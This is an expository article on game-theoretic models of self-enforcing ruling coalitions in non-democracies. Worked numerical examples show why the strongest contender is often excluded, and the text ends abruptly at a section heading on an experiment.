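# Why the strongest contender can be excluded from a self-enforcing ruling coalition

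## How a ruling coalition forms when no promise can be enforced

A ruling coalition is a group of people or factions who hold power together and share its benefits, such as offices, money, land and the right to make decisions. Examples include juntas, revolutionary committees and the inner circles of one-party states. Theories of coalition formation try to predict who will belong to such a group. One branch covers settings in which contenders have unequal power, the stronger side in any split can remove the weaker side for good, and no promise holds once someone gains by breaking it. In these settings, a coalition lasts only if no group inside it both can and wants to throw out the rest. The best-known finding is that the most powerful contender often ends up outside the coalition, unless it can beat all the others together.

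This setting is harsh but realistic. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, point out that no dictator rules alone, and they cite the political scientist Milan Svolik's estimate that coups brought down 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. Most coup organisers are people the ruler once needed. A minister who helps a general into power in return for control of the treasury has only the general's word, since no court will hear the complaint if the general changes his mind.

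The minister has reason to worry about two promises. The general may go back on the agreed shares. If a contender with power 1 and a contender with power 10 agree to split everything evenly, nothing holds the stronger one to the agreement once they have won. The general may also drop the minister altogether. Both the general and the minister lack commitment, the ability to make a promise that one will keep even when breaking it would be to one's advantage.

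Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin modeled this setting in *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006) and published a revised version in 2008. Each contender's power is a fixed positive number, which may represent guns, votes, money or anything else that counts in a struggle. A contender can be a single person or a faction that has settled its internal quarrels and acts as one. A coalition's power is the sum of its members' powers.

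A coalition is *winning* within a group if its power exceeds α times the power of the whole group, where α is a threshold of at least 1/2 and less than 1. All the examples below set α to 1/2, which is majority rule weighted by power. A winning coalition can eliminate everyone else, and it never fails if it tries. In practice, elimination may mean killing people, exiling them or removing them from a committee, but in the model it means only that the losers get nothing, vote on nothing and never come back.

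Each elimination reduces the total power, and the threshold then applies to the new total. A contender who starts with well under half of the power may therefore hold more than half of what remains after others are eliminated, even though their own power has not grown.

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that everyone would rather be in the ruling coalition than out of it, that someone who is out does not care who is in, and that a member prefers the coalition in which their own share of the total power is largest. Dividing the spoils in proportion to power satisfies these assumptions: a contender with power 4 in a coalition with total power 12 receives 4/12 of whatever there is to divide. Proportional division has some support from parliamentary government, where a party's share of cabinet posts tends to follow its share of the coalition's seats. Since a contender's own power is fixed, their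 share is larger in a coalition with less total power. Members common to two coalitions therefore all prefer the one with less total power, and the later argument relies on this agreement.

### Two contenders, then three

Take two contenders with powers 4 and 5. Half the total is 4.5, so the contender with 5 is a winning coalition alone, and removes the other to keep everything. The same would happen with powers 100 and 101, because the size of the gap doesn't matter. A pair survives only if their powers are exactly equal, because then neither has more than half. A member who can remove all the others alone is a *dominant member*, and under majority rule every unequal pair has one.

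Suppose instead that there are three contenders, A, B and C, with power 3, 4 and 5. Their total power is 12, so a winning coalition needs more than 6. No contender has that much alone, but any two do together, so it seems that two of them should unite against the third.

Suppose B and C consider removing A. Together they hold 9 of the 12, which is enough to do it. Removing A would raise B's share from 4/12 to 4/9 and C's from 5/12 to 5/9, but C would then hold 5 of the remaining 9 and would remove B. B can see this coming and refuses to join, preferring a third of the whole to nothing. A has the same reason to refuse a plot with C against B, which would leave it with 3 against C's 5, or a plot with B against C, which would leave it with 3 against B's 4. Each plot fails because it needs the help of the weaker plotter, who would be removed next.

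The three stay together, even though any two could crush the third, because no two of them can trust each other. The main insight of their work, according to Acemoglu and colleagues, is that a coalition holds because the smaller coalitions that could overthrow it would not themselves hold. The same reasoning applies to any three contenders of unequal power if none is as strong as the other two combined. From this, the economists predict that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones.

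The argument suggests calling a coalition *self-enforcing* if it contains no smaller coalition that is both winning and self-enforcing. The definition is not circular, because it refers only to smaller coalitions and ends at a single person, who is always self-enforcing. The coalition {4, 5} is not self-enforcing, because it contains {5}, which is winning and self-enforcing. The coalition {3, 4, 5} is self-enforcing, because its only winning subcoalitions are the three pairs, and each pair has a dominant member and so is not self-enforcing.

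A 1962 theory by the political scientist William Riker gives a different answer for the same three contenders. Riker argued that coalitions tend towards the smallest size that still wins, which here means A and B, with 7 of the 12. Acemoglu and colleagues show that the lightest winning coalition does take over if contenders can first merge into a party that binds its members permanently and acts as one. The lack of commitment therefore helps C, the strongest of the three, which has a place in the coalition because A and B cannot bind themselves.

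Some empirical work also fits the picture of members who stay because none can safely move. Egorov and Sonin report an argument by Newson and Trebbi that many dictatorships are ordinarily in a standoff between factions that cannot defeat one another, so the usual image of a winner-take-all fight is misleading. The standoff in {3, 4, 5} differs because two of the factions could defeat the third, but they hold back because the stronger of the two could then eliminate the weaker in the next round.

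### The game

To say precisely what "the following round" means, one needs rules of play. In the 2008 version of the model they run as follows.

1. Chance picks a member of the current coalition, who proposes a set of current members to keep. The set may include everybody.
2. The members of the proposed set vote on it, one after another, each knowing how the earlier ones voted.
3. If the members who vote yes have more than α times the power of the current coalition, the proposal passes. Those in the proposed set eliminate everyone else, each survivor pays a very small cost, and play returns to step 1 with the smaller group. If the proposed set was the whole current coalition, the game ends.
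4. If the proposal fails, chance picks another member who has not yet made a proposal in this round. When everyone has had a turn and nothing has passed, the game ends.

The contenders left at the end form the ruling coalition and take their shares. With four contenders, the game ends after at most ten proposals: four in the first round, three in the next if only one person has been eliminated, and so on.

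Every contender knows everyone's power and reasons backwards from the end, as B did above. No contender can offer another a larger share than the other's power will bring in the final coalition, so nobody can win votes by promising more. These are strong assumptions, and several of them matter to the result. Egorov and Sonin themselves warn against treating such a game as a description of an actual dictatorship. They see it as a tool for studying institutions, just as a game between an owner and a manager is a tool for studying firms.

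### Four axioms and a recursion

Acemoglu and colleagues found a much shorter method than working out the game's equilibrium by hand, proposal by proposal. They leave out the proposals and ballots and look for a rule, φ, that takes any group of contenders and returns the coalition that will rule it. They impose four axioms on this rule.

The inclusion axiom is that every group has some ruling coalition, whose members all come from that group, so anyone already eliminated cannot return. The power axiom is that the ruling coalition must be winning within the group. The enforcement axiom is that the ruling coalition must be stable once it is alone, meaning that φ applied to it must give the same coalition back. The last axiom, group rationality, is that if two coalitions are both winning and self-enforcing, the lighter one prevails.

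Group rationality is a reasonable assumption because the people who belong to both of two competing coalitions can decide between them. Two coalitions that each hold more than half of the total power must share some members. Those members prefer the lighter coalition because they get a larger share in it. They can also block the heavier one, because its other members are all outside the lighter coalition and so hold less than half of the power between them.

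Exactly one rule satisfies the four axioms, and one can compute it from the bottom up:

- A single contender rules a group of one.
- For a larger group X, list all the smaller coalitions inside X that are winning within X and self-enforcing. Call the list M(X).
- If M(X) is empty, X rules itself, which is to say that X is self-enforcing. If M(X) is not empty, the lightest coalition in M(X) rules.

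The coalition φ(X) is the one with the least power in M(X) ∪ {X}. Since X has more power than any of its proper subsets, φ(X) = X only when M(X) is empty.

Only one rule satisfies all the axioms. Suppose that two rules satisfy them and agree about every group of up to, say, four contenders. The two rules then agree about which coalitions of that size or smaller are self-enforcing. For a group of five, the power and enforcement axioms allow only the self-enforcing coalitions that are also winning, plus the group of five itself, and group rationality selects the lightest. The two rules therefore agree about groups of five, then groups of six, and so on. Each axiom looks mild on its own, but enforcement connects them by making the answer for each group depend on the answers for all the groups inside it.

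### Working out {3, 4, 5, 10}

Suppose a fourth contender, D, with power 10, joins A, B and C. The total power is now 22, so a winning coalition needs more than 11. D is twice as strong as the next strongest contender but still cannot win alone.

Each single contender is self-enforcing, but none is winning. None of the six pairs is self-enforcing, because the stronger member of each pair is dominant. Of the four coalitions of three, {3, 4, 5} is self-enforcing, for the reasons given above. The other three all contain D, and D is dominant in each. Even in {4, 5, 10}, where D's partners are as strong as they can be, D has 10 of the total 19, which is more than half.

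The table has all the coalitions that can win within the group of four.

| Coalition | Power | Self-enforcing? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| {3, 4, 5} | 12 | Yes | No member has more than 6, and every pair has a dominant member |
| {3, 10} | 13 | No | D has more than 6.5 |
| {4, 10} | 14 | No | D has more than 7 |
| {5, 10} | 15 | No | D has more than 7.5 |
| {3, 4, 10} | 17 | No | D has more than 8.5 |
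| {3, 5, 10} | 18 | No | D has more than 9 |
| {4, 5, 10} | 19 | No | D has more than 9.5 |
| {3, 4, 5, 10} | 22 | No | It contains {3, 4, 5}, which is winning and self-enforcing |

{3, 4, 5} is the only smaller coalition that is both winning and self-enforcing, so it is the only member of M, and it rules. A, B and C eliminate D and then stop, because they have reached the standoff of the previous example. With proportional sharing, A gets 3/12, B 4/12 and C 5/12, or 25, 33 and 42 per cent. If all four had stayed together, A, B and C would have received roughly 14, 18 and 23 per cent, and D, who now gets nothing, would have received 45 per cent.

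D has plenty of possible allies but cannot win them over. Suppose D proposes to C that the two of them remove A and B. They could do it, with 15 of the 22, but D would then have 10 of the remaining 15 and would remove C. Suppose instead that D proposes to B and C that the three of them remove only A, the weakest. They could do that too, but D would then have 10 of the remaining 19 and would remove both B and C. Any plan D suggests, short of keeping everybody, ends with D alone, and the people D needs for the plan know it. D would gladly promise not to remove them, but they have no reason to believe it, because D would be better off breaking the promise and nobody could stop D. D can sincerely propose keeping everybody, but A, B and C can do better without D, and together they have the votes.

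The strongest contender is not always excluded. With powers 2, 4, 7 and 10, the total is 23 and the ruling coalition is {4, 7, 10}, which leaves out the weakest contender. The contender with 10 is not dominant in this coalition because the other two have 11 together. Every other winning coalition of two or three has a dominant member.

In *Too Big to Prevail*, Ke, Morath and colleagues (2021) use the term "paradox of power" for results in which more power can lower a contender's chance of being in the ruling coalition. They link their work to both the 2008 model and an old theme in international relations, that states often ally against the strongest state (balancing) instead of with it (bandwagoning). Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, had used the phrase for a different claim, that poorer or smaller contenders often gain ground on richer ones because they have an incentive to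 put relatively more into fighting. His claim is about how hard each side fights rather than who allies with whom, and it no longer holds once conflict is decisive enough.

### Why the game gives the same answer

The axioms select {3, 4, 5}. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that contenders who propose and vote in their own interest also arrive at the coalition the axioms select. The game always has an equilibrium in which the coalition φ(N) rules, where N is the whole group, and it forms after at most one elimination. If no two coalitions have exactly the same power, every equilibrium of the kind they consider ends with φ(N) ruling.

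With {3, 4, 5, 10}, if A, B or C goes first, that contender proposes {3, 4, 5}, and all three vote yes. If D goes first, D proposes keeping everyone, the others vote no, and one of them then proposes {3, 4, 5}.

The proof that this works in general is by induction on the size of the group. For the main step, suppose the claim already holds for all groups smaller than N. Let M be the coalition that the recursion gives for N, and suppose M will form if the current proposal, some other coalition X, is voted down. Everyone can work out that if X passes, further eliminations will follow until φ(X) rules.

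Who votes yes? Members of X who would not survive into φ(X) vote no. If they belong to M, they would be giving up a share for nothing. If they do not belong to M, they get nothing either way, and a yes would cost them the small charge for taking part in an elimination. So only the members of φ(X) can be in favour, and X can pass only if they have enough power without anybody else's help, that is, only if φ(X) is winning within N. But φ(X) is self-enforcing too, and M is the lightest coalition that is both. Anybody who belongs to both M and φ(X) therefore prefers M and votes no. That leaves the members of φ(X) who are not in M, and they cannot carry the vote, since M has more than half of all the power and they have some part of the rest. X fails. (If X would lead to M by a longer road, the members of M vote no as well, to save themselves the cost of the extra round.)

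In the argument just given, the small cost only makes doomed contenders vote no and keeps the members of M from reaching the same outcome by a longer route, but without it the result can fail. Acemoglu and colleagues show this with the powers 2, 4, 7 and 10. The coalition {4, 7, 10} is going to form, so the contender with 2 will lose everything. Suppose the contender with 10 proposes the pair {2, 10} instead. Together they have 12 of the 23 units of power, so the proposal passes if 2 agrees, and 10 then removes 2 at once and rules alone. Since 2 loses everything either way, voting yes is as rational as voting no if eliminations have no cost. There is then an equilibrium in which 2 votes yes and 10 ends up ruling alone, provided that 2 or 10 has the first turn; if 4 or 7 goes first, {4, 7, 10} rules. With any positive cost, however small, 2 votes no and this equilibrium disappears.

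An arbitrarily small organisational cost is enough in the model, but a doomed member of a real politburo may have a grudge that could easily outweigh it. The example shows that when people with nothing left to lose can still vote, the model's prediction depends on how they choose when they are indifferent.

Having the members vote one after another also rules out a silly kind of equilibrium. The 2006 version, in which they vote simultaneously, allows it. Suppose that with {3, 4, 5, 10} everybody votes no to every proposal in simultaneous ballots. No single contender can change any outcome by switching to yes, because none of them has more than 11. All four therefore stay in power, and A, B and C forgo a gain they could have had. In sequential voting, if the proposal is {3, 4, 5} and A and B have already voted yes, C's vote decides whether C gets 5/12 or something worse, so C votes yes. B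 votes yes knowing that C will follow, and A votes yes knowing that both will. For the simultaneous version, Acemoglu and colleagues had to exclude the silly equilibria with a stricter definition, which requires each contender's vote to be the best one whatever the others do at that ballot, given how everyone will play afterwards. They note that sequential voting leads to the same ruling coalition whichever order the members vote in.

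The coalition also follows from the *core*, which in cooperative game theory is the set of divisions that no coalition can improve upon for all of its own members. For {3, 4, 5} the only division in the core is 3/12, 4/12, 5/12. B and C have the power to impose 0, 4/9, 5/9, which would give both a larger share. But they may impose only divisions that would survive among the people left, and the only such division between B and C gives C everything, so B will not join C in excluding A.

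The axioms, the game and the core all lead to the same coalition. The three economists attribute this agreement to two requirements that all three methods share: the rulers must have enough power, and no viable group among them can break away. Still, the agreement shows that the answer does not depend on the details of who proposes what and when. Any reason to doubt the answer would therefore lie in the shared assumptions, such as the lack of commitment or the certainty of elimination.

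### Ties, sizes and fragility

The ruling coalition is unique only if there are no ties, meaning that no two coalitions have exactly equal power. Suppose that three contenders each have power 1. Any two can remove the third, and the resulting pair is self-enforcing because neither partner has more than half of their combined power of 2. The recursion therefore gives all three pairs as possible ruling coalitions. If powers are drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability of a tie is zero, which is why the ruling coalition is called "generically" unique. This is a good enough reason to ignore ties when power means guns or money, but when it means votes and everyone has one, ties are normal and the theory gives no way to choose among the possible coalitions.

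Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, when there are no ties, a small enough change in anyone's power leaves the ruling coalition unchanged. If D had power 9.5 or 11 instead of 10, {3, 4, 5} would still rule. Adding a few contenders with negligible power doesn't change the coalition either.

Under majority rule, and leaving ties aside, the ruling coalition can have any number of members except two. One can build a self-enforcing coalition of a given size by starting with a contender of power 2, giving each later one except the last more power than all the earlier ones together, and giving the last one exactly 1 less than the sum of the rest. For four members, this can yield {2, 3, 6, 10}. The contender with 10 would be dominant if any of the others were missing, and the contender with 6 would be dominant if the one with 10 were missing, so all four need each other. The strongest contender has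 power 10, as in {3, 4, 5, 10}, but this time is safe.

Much more definite predictions are possible when the contenders are nearly equal in power. A coalition of three is then self-enforcing, but a coalition of four is not, because any three members can remove the fourth and then hold together. Any three members of a group of five can likewise remove the other two, and in a group of six the strongest three can remove the rest because they hold slightly more than half the power. A group of seven is self-enforcing because three members are too few to win, and a group of four, five or six would not itself be self-enforcing. The next stable size is fifteen, and the general formula is 2ᵏ − 1, where k is a whole number. Adding an eighth member of roughly equal power to a council of seven would therefore put every member at risk of a purge, because any seven of the eight could remove the other one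 and be stable again.

More generally, under majority rule, merging two separate self-enforcing coalitions never produces a self-enforcing one (ties aside), because the stronger of the two has more than half of the combined power and can hold together without the other. A single person counts as a self-enforcing coalition, so adding any one contender to a self-enforcing coalition, however weak, makes it unstable. Removing a member also makes it unstable, because if the smaller coalition were self-enforcing, the original coalition could not have been. In {3, 4, 5}, for example, if A dies naturally, C has 5 of the remaining 9 units of power and can remove B, which is the position B refused to join C in removing A to avoid.

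## How a contender's share changes as their own power grows

Small changes in power leave the ruling coalition unchanged, so a member who gets slightly stronger takes a larger share. Larger changes can bring a different coalition to power. The effect on a single contender is easiest to see when A, B and C have fixed powers of 3, 4 and 5 and D's power, d, rises from zero. Majority rule and proportional sharing apply unless stated otherwise.

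A, B and C, with powers 3, 4 and 5, can always hold together as a trio, and they have a majority whenever d is below 12. In that range, D gets a share only by belonging to a lighter coalition that also wins and holds. Pairs don't hold, because the stronger partner removes the weaker one. The lightest trio that includes D is A, B and D, with power 7 + d. It always wins, since only C, with power 5, opposes it. It holds if no member outweighs the other two, which requires d to be between 1 and 7, and it is lighter than A, B and C if d is below 5. D therefore gets a share through this trio when d is between 1 and 5. The trios that contain both C and D are heavier and add no further cases.

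| D's power | Ruling coalition | D's share |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | A, B, C | 0 |
| Between 1 and 5 | A, B, D | d/(7 + d), rising from 1/8 to 5/12 |
| Between 5 and 12 | A, B, C | 0 |
| Above 12 | D alone | 1 |

(The table ignores exact ties between D and another contender.)

D's share jumps when d, its power, passes 1, 5 and 12. With d at 0.9, A and B could expel C, but B's 4 would then outweigh the 3.9 of A and D together, and B would expel them both. A therefore stays with C. With d at 1.1, A and D together have 4.1, so B cannot expel them, and A can safely help expel C. A's share rises from 25 to 37 per cent and B's from 33 to 49 per cent. D gets about 14 per cent because it is just strong enough to protect A from B, while C loses its whole share even though its power has not changed.

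The same thing happens to D when d passes 5. A and B need a third member to stop one of them from eliminating the other, and they choose the weaker of the two available. With d at 4.9, they choose D, who gets 41 per cent. With d at 5.1, a trio of A, B and D would still be stable, but A would get 24.8 per cent in it and can get 25 per cent with C instead. D loses a share of more than 40 per cent because A and B each gain a fraction of a percentage point by choosing C. Above 9 there is a further obstacle, since D would outweigh the other two members of any trio. Above 12, D outweighs the other three contenders together and can rule alone.

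So D is better off with 2 than with 11. Growing can also hurt a contender who is already the strongest, so the loss doesn't depend on overtaking anyone. Acemoglu and colleagues show this with an example of five contenders. Four have powers 2, 10, 15 and 20, and the fifth, E, is the strongest throughout. When E has 21, the ruling coalition is {2, 20, 21}, in which the other two have 22 together, just enough to restrain E. E's share is 49 per cent. When E has 40, the contenders with 2 and 20 can no longer restrain E, and {10, 15, 20} rules with 45 of the 87 units. E gets nothing. The contender with 2, who was needed only to help restrain E at 21, is also excluded, while the contenders with 10 and 15 get in even though their own power hasn't changed.

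A strong contender who is excluded at one level of power may be included at a higher level that is still short of outright dominance. If E grows from 40 to 44, {10, 15, 20} has 45 of 91 units, just short of a majority. The contender with 2 could give them a majority but refuses, because the other three would expel that contender straight after E. No other majority would be stable either, so all five stay, and E has 48 per cent of the total power. Acemoglu and colleagues have a general result for cases where the strongest contender would outweigh all the others combined if the weakest were missing, but does not outweigh them with the weakest present. Either everybody stays or the strongest contender is excluded, because any smaller coalition that included the strongest would have a dominant member. E is in this position at 46 and stays. D is in this position between 9 and 12 but is excluded,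 because A, B and C can win without help and then form a stable coalition.

### Becoming weaker on purpose

A contender with 7.5 units of power gets nothing when the others have 3, 4 and 5, but would get about 40 per cent with between 4 and 5 units. The same three economists discussed this case as the "desire to be weak" in a 2009 article. They had already suggested in a footnote to their 2006 working paper that people might voluntarily give up their guns as a commitment not to overpower the members of a coalition they would like to join.

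Giving up 2.6 of its 7.5 units makes up for D's inability to make binding promises, since with 4.9 units D can't remove A and B and has no need to promise that it won't. This works only if A and B believe that D has just 4.9 units. In the model they do, because they know everyone's power. But if D had only hidden the 2.6 units, it could recover them after A and B expelled C, and its 7.5 units would then beat their combined 7. A and B would need C's help to stop D, but C can't return once expelled.

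A and B should therefore want to see D's power cut, and to know that D can't undo the cut later, because D could remove them by rebuilding to anything above 7. Destroying an arsenal in front of witnesses might satisfy them. It is harder to see what would if D's power consists of loyal officers, or of knowing how to build the arsenal. If D starts from 6, A and B need less assurance, because they would still outweigh D even if the cut were completely fake. At worst, they would get a slightly smaller share than they expected.

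C can disarm too. When D drops to 4.9, C becomes the more powerful candidate and loses their place, so C has a reason to drop to 4.8, which gives D a reason to go lower still. The calculation for a contender at 7.5 holds the power of the other three fixed. If everyone can disarm, disarming first is worth less than it appears from the table.

Contenders could also hand power to one another instead of destroying it. Suppose that, under majority rule, the whole group is self-enforcing and its lightest winning coalition has at least three members. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that those members can then redistribute power among themselves so that they become the ruling coalition and each gets a larger share than before. They conjecture that the same is true for higher thresholds, but have no proof.

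In the group {2, 3, 6, 10}, the contender with 6 can gain a larger share by giving some power away. At first all four need one another, so the contender with 10 is safe. The lightest winning coalition is {2, 3, 6}, with 11 of the 21 units, but it doesn't form because the contender with 6 would hold more than half of its power. If that contender gives half a unit to each of the other two, the powers become 2.5, 3.5 and 5. No member then holds more than half of the trio's power, so the trio can expel the contender with 10 and remain stable. The giver's share rises from 29 per cent of the whole to 45 per cent, and the recipients' shares roughly double.

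The power has to stay within the trio here. If the contender with 6 destroyed enough power to stop dominating the contenders with 2 and 3, they would fall below 5. The three would then have less than 10 together, and the strongest contender would remove them all.

The theorem proves only that a suitable redistribution exists. It does not describe how the members would agree on it, and the contender with 10 can't make a counteroffer. The giver must also be unable to take the transfer back. If that condition holds, the members don't need to trust one another about anything else, and the strongest contender's safety in a group like {2, 3, 6, 10} depends on power being difficult to transfer.

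### Racing past the upper limit

D could instead try to increase its power from 7.5 to above 12, which would give it everything. Cutting its power to just under 5 would give it a share of nearly 5/12. If a failed attempt means exclusion, and D cares only about its average share, then the attempt is better than the cut when its chance of success is above 5/12, or about 42 per cent.

That comparison assumes that A and B would believe in the cut. If they wouldn't, D gets nothing from either disarming or staying at 7.5, so D should try to grow however poor the odds are. So the harder it is to disarm verifiably, the more reason contenders in this range have to grow. The choice also depends on how far a contender is from each limit. A contender at 5.5 needs to lose only a little over half a unit to get back in and would have to more than double their power to win outright, whereas a contender at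 11 is close to the upper limit. E, at 40 in the five-person example, doesn't even need to become dominant, because any power above 43 forces the others to keep everybody.

A, B and C can make the same calculation. They can expel D while d is below 12, but once d is above 12 they can't, and D expels them. They lose nothing by acting at once, since they want D removed anyway. In the basic game they do act at once, so no race takes place. A race can occur only if they are delayed, because they don't notice D's growth, can't meet, or have to wait for an opportunity to act.

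Delay also makes D harder to remove, and eventually impossible. While d is below 6, B and C have a majority by themselves. Above 6, removing D takes all three of the others, so any one of them can save D by hesitating or taking a bribe (although a bribe from someone about to become dominant isn't worth much). In a larger group where no particular member is needed, each may instead leave the job to the others.

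A contender who is expected to grow can lose their place even earlier than the table indicates. If D's power will stay at 4.5, A and B prefer D to C. But if they expect D to pass 7 in a year or two, D will remove both of them later if they expel C today. They will therefore keep C, who is more powerful and leaves them a smaller share, because C isn't growing. A promise by D to stop at 5 would solve the problem, but nobody can enforce it. The growing contender is then excluded at every level of power below 12, including levels at which the same contender would have been included if their power were constant.

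Luo (2023), in *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics*, includes timing in a model with only a ruler and an opposition. The ruler's power is the probability that the ruler would win a fight between them. Opportunities arise from time to time for the opposition to start a fight and for the ruler to grab more power, up to a fixed limit. An opposition that expects another grab has a reason to fight when it gets the opportunity, while its chances are still decent, even if it would accept the current division of power.

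### When winning itself makes the winners stronger

So far we have not said where D's extra power comes from. In practice, people who seize a treasury can buy guns with it. *Self-enforcing coalitions with power accumulation* (Jandoc and Juarez, 2017) models this process. In its models, the strongest coalition takes a resource and divides it, each member's power rises with the share they receive, and the losers may take part in later rounds. Jandoc's doctoral dissertation, *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation* (2016), gives the details and also covers the case in which losers are permanently excluded.

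The winning coalition divides a prize of fixed size in every round, either equally or in proportion to power, and the rounds go on forever. Each member's winnings are added one for one to their power. Everybody looks infinitely far ahead and cares about their long-run share. A coalition is self-enforcing if the rule that selects it would select it again after its members have collected their winnings. Among self-enforcing coalitions, members want the one that gives them the best long-run share.

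Growth makes no difference if losers are excluded permanently and shares are proportional to power. With a prize of 6, the powers of A, B and C grow from 3, 4 and 5 to 4.5, 6 and 7.5 after one round, so the ratios between them don't change. Jandoc proves that the recursion for groups without growth is still the only rule that satisfies the axioms. The table for D therefore holds for a prize of any size.

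Equal shares help the strongest contender find partners, because adding the same amount to everyone's power narrows the relative gaps. In Jandoc's example, four contenders have powers 1, 1.5, 8 and 10. Without growth, all four stay together because every trio has a member stronger than the other two combined. That member is the contender with 10 in any trio that includes them, and the contender with 8 in {1, 1.5, 8}. If the trio {1.5, 8, 10} divides a prize of 1.2 equally, its members' powers rise to 1.9, 8.4 and 10.4, and the strongest still outweighs the other two, by 10.4 to 10.3. With a prize of 2.4, their powers rise to 2.3, 8.8 and 10.8. The other two then outweigh the strongest, by 11.1 to 10.8, and the trio can drop the contender with 1.

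The same reasoning applies when D has 10 and A, B and C have 3, 4 and 5. A trio of B, C and D holds if D's 10 plus a third of the prize is less than B and C's combined 9 plus two thirds of it, which is true when the prize is above 3. B and C would get a third of every prize with either A or D as their partner, so they have no reason to prefer A, and D's exclusion is no longer certain. But this result depends heavily on the order of events. Before the first prize arrives, D has 10 of the trio's 19 units and could remove B and C immediately. Jandoc's rounds don't give D that opportunity, but a real contender in D's position might have it.

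Equal sharing can also leave no coalition stable. In Jandoc's example, eight contenders have powers of 20, 15, 14, 13, 12, 11, 10 and 5, and the prize is 10. The strongest three have 49 of the 100 units, so no trio can win at the start. Any coalition of four to seven members breaks up after receiving the prize, because three of its members can then take over and remain stable. If all eight stay, their powers become more and more alike, and eventually seven of them can drop the eighth. Jandoc shows that the analysis must be limited to groups containing a winning coalition of a suitable size (3, 7, 15 and so on) whose members are close enough in power after receiving the prize.

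Letting the losers survive changes the outcome much more. With equal shares, the only rule that satisfies Jandoc's axioms (one of which says that contenders with no power don't affect the outcome) picks the smallest winning coalitions whose size is a power of two. Pairs are now stable, though they almost never are in the original model. Suppose that D, with 10 units of power, joins A, with 3. D starts with less than half of the 22 units and receives exactly half of every prize, so D never holds more than half of the total. B and C protect A from D even though they are outside the coalition, because their power still counts toward that total.

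This reverses the result for D. When d is between 6 and 12, D has a majority with any one of the others, and no two of the others have a majority without D. Every winning pair therefore includes D, who gets half the prize in the range where the original model gives D nothing. In that model, the others exclude D because D could overpower any partner once the remaining contenders were gone. Here those contenders stay, so D's partner doesn't face that risk.

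Coalitions are least stable when members divide the prize in proportion to their power and the losers survive. Take five contenders with 23, 21, 20, 19 and 17 units of power, and a prize of 1. The weakest trio, {20, 19, 17}, has 56 of the 100 units and wins. After three rounds its strongest member has grown from 20 to 21.07, passing the outsider with 21. The two weaker members would now get larger shares with the outsider, so they switch. In this form of the paradox of power, a contender loses their place in the ruling coalition because belonging to it made them stronger. In Jandoc's group of 1, 1.5, 8 and 10 with a prize of 3, the two weakest can alternate between the two strongest in this way, always dropping the one who has just been winning.

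By the same reasoning, if A, B and C exclude D when its power is 10, D would only need to wait. Once the three have won prizes adding up to 12, their power has doubled to 6, 8 and 10, and C is as powerful as D. One more prize makes C more powerful than D, and A and B would then prefer D to C as a partner.

No rule satisfies all of Jandoc's axioms in this case. Suppose there are three contenders, none of them dominant, and two of them rule. The stronger partner keeps getting more than half of each prize, while the outsider's power becomes negligible by comparison, so the stronger partner eventually has a majority alone. A pair therefore can't last, and all three would have to rule together whenever nobody is dominant, which conflicts with the axiom about powerless contenders. Stability is possible if one drops that axiom and fixes in advance which coalitions may form, so that any two of them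 either share no members or one contains the other. Contenders can then no longer switch partners freely, but the model doesn't explain who would draw up the list of coalitions or enforce it. The model also takes as given whether losers survive, although the winners would often decide that. When shares are equal and the prize is small, whether losers survive determines whether a contender in D's position is excluded or gets half the prize.

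## What short-sighted players do

A, B and C, with powers 3, 4 and 5, stay together because A can see that helping B remove C would leave A alone with B. If A doesn't see this or doesn't care, nothing holds the trio together. The economist Gordon Tullock thought juntas usually end this way. "Empirically the Junta characteristically shrinks to one man", he wrote in 1987. *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) quotes the line as a forceful statement of a popular view that dictatorships soon decay into rule by one person because they have no strong institutions to keep a group of rulers in agreement or to settle who succeeds whom.

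In a 2009 multi-period model, the three economists find that a junta shrinks to one ruler when its members care little about the future. Suppose A, B and C have powers of 3, 4 and 5, and each wants the largest share they can get right now. A would get 3/7 with B, 3/8 with C, and 3/12 if everybody stayed, so A prefers to rule with B. B would get 4/7 with A and only 4/9 with C, so B prefers to rule with A. Together they have 7 of the 12 units of power, and they remove C, the strongest member. B then has 4 of the remaining 7 units and removes A.

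A and B first exclude C, the strongest of the three, because they want the large share that C's 5 units would have earned C, not because they fear it. With foresight, they would have kept C. B, the second strongest, ends up with everything.

Under majority rule, short-sighted contenders purge one another until only one is left, however many there are at the start, unless the last two are exactly tied. In any group of three or more, the weakest member has at most a third of the power, so the others can remove that member, keep a majority and increase their own shares. In a pair, the stronger member removes the weaker.

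If D, with power 10, joins the contenders, the lightest winning coalition is A, B and C, with 12 units of power. The next lightest is A and D, with 13. Short-sighted contenders therefore remove D first, as far-sighted ones do, but they go on to remove C and then A. Someone who saw only D's removal could not tell whether the contenders acted out of fear or greed.

If D has 8 instead, the two motives lead to different outcomes. A and D together have 11 of the 20 units, which is a majority but less than the trio's 12. If A is short-sighted, A joins D, because 3/11 is a larger share than the 3/12 available with B and C. D then has 8 of the remaining 11 units and takes everything. If A is far-sighted, A refuses, and A, B and C remove D. The same is true whenever D's power is between 6 and 9. Below 6, A and D don't have a majority, and above 9, the trio has less power than A and D. Between 6 and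 9, D is excluded only because A fears being removed next.

### How impatient a plotter has to be

A contender may foresee the next purge and still help with this one, because the gain comes sooner than the loss. This timing matters only if the rulers receive something while the purges continue, rather than only after they have stopped.

Suppose that the ruling coalition divides a prize every year and that B needs a year after C's removal before moving against A. If A joins B, A gets 3/7 of one year's prize and then nothing. If A refuses and the trio lasts, A gets 1/4 of the prize every year. If A values a payment next year at a fraction δ of the same payment now, refusing is worth (1/4)/(1 − δ) of a year's prize. Joining B is better only if δ is below 5/12, which means that A values next year's income at less than about 42 per cent of this year's. That would be extreme.

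The impatience A needs to join B is no longer extreme if B must wait longer before the second purge. With ten years between the two purges, A does better by joining B if A discounts the future by a little more than 8 per cent a year, which includes the chance that illness or a foreign army will end A's career anyway. The trio is therefore safest where one purge can quickly follow another. A contender who is certain to be purged next, but not for a decade, may reasonably take the larger share.

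Contenders who fail to look ahead will join B whatever the timing. Experimenters can isolate this failure by paying people only for the final coalition.

### Students with powers 20, 35 and 45

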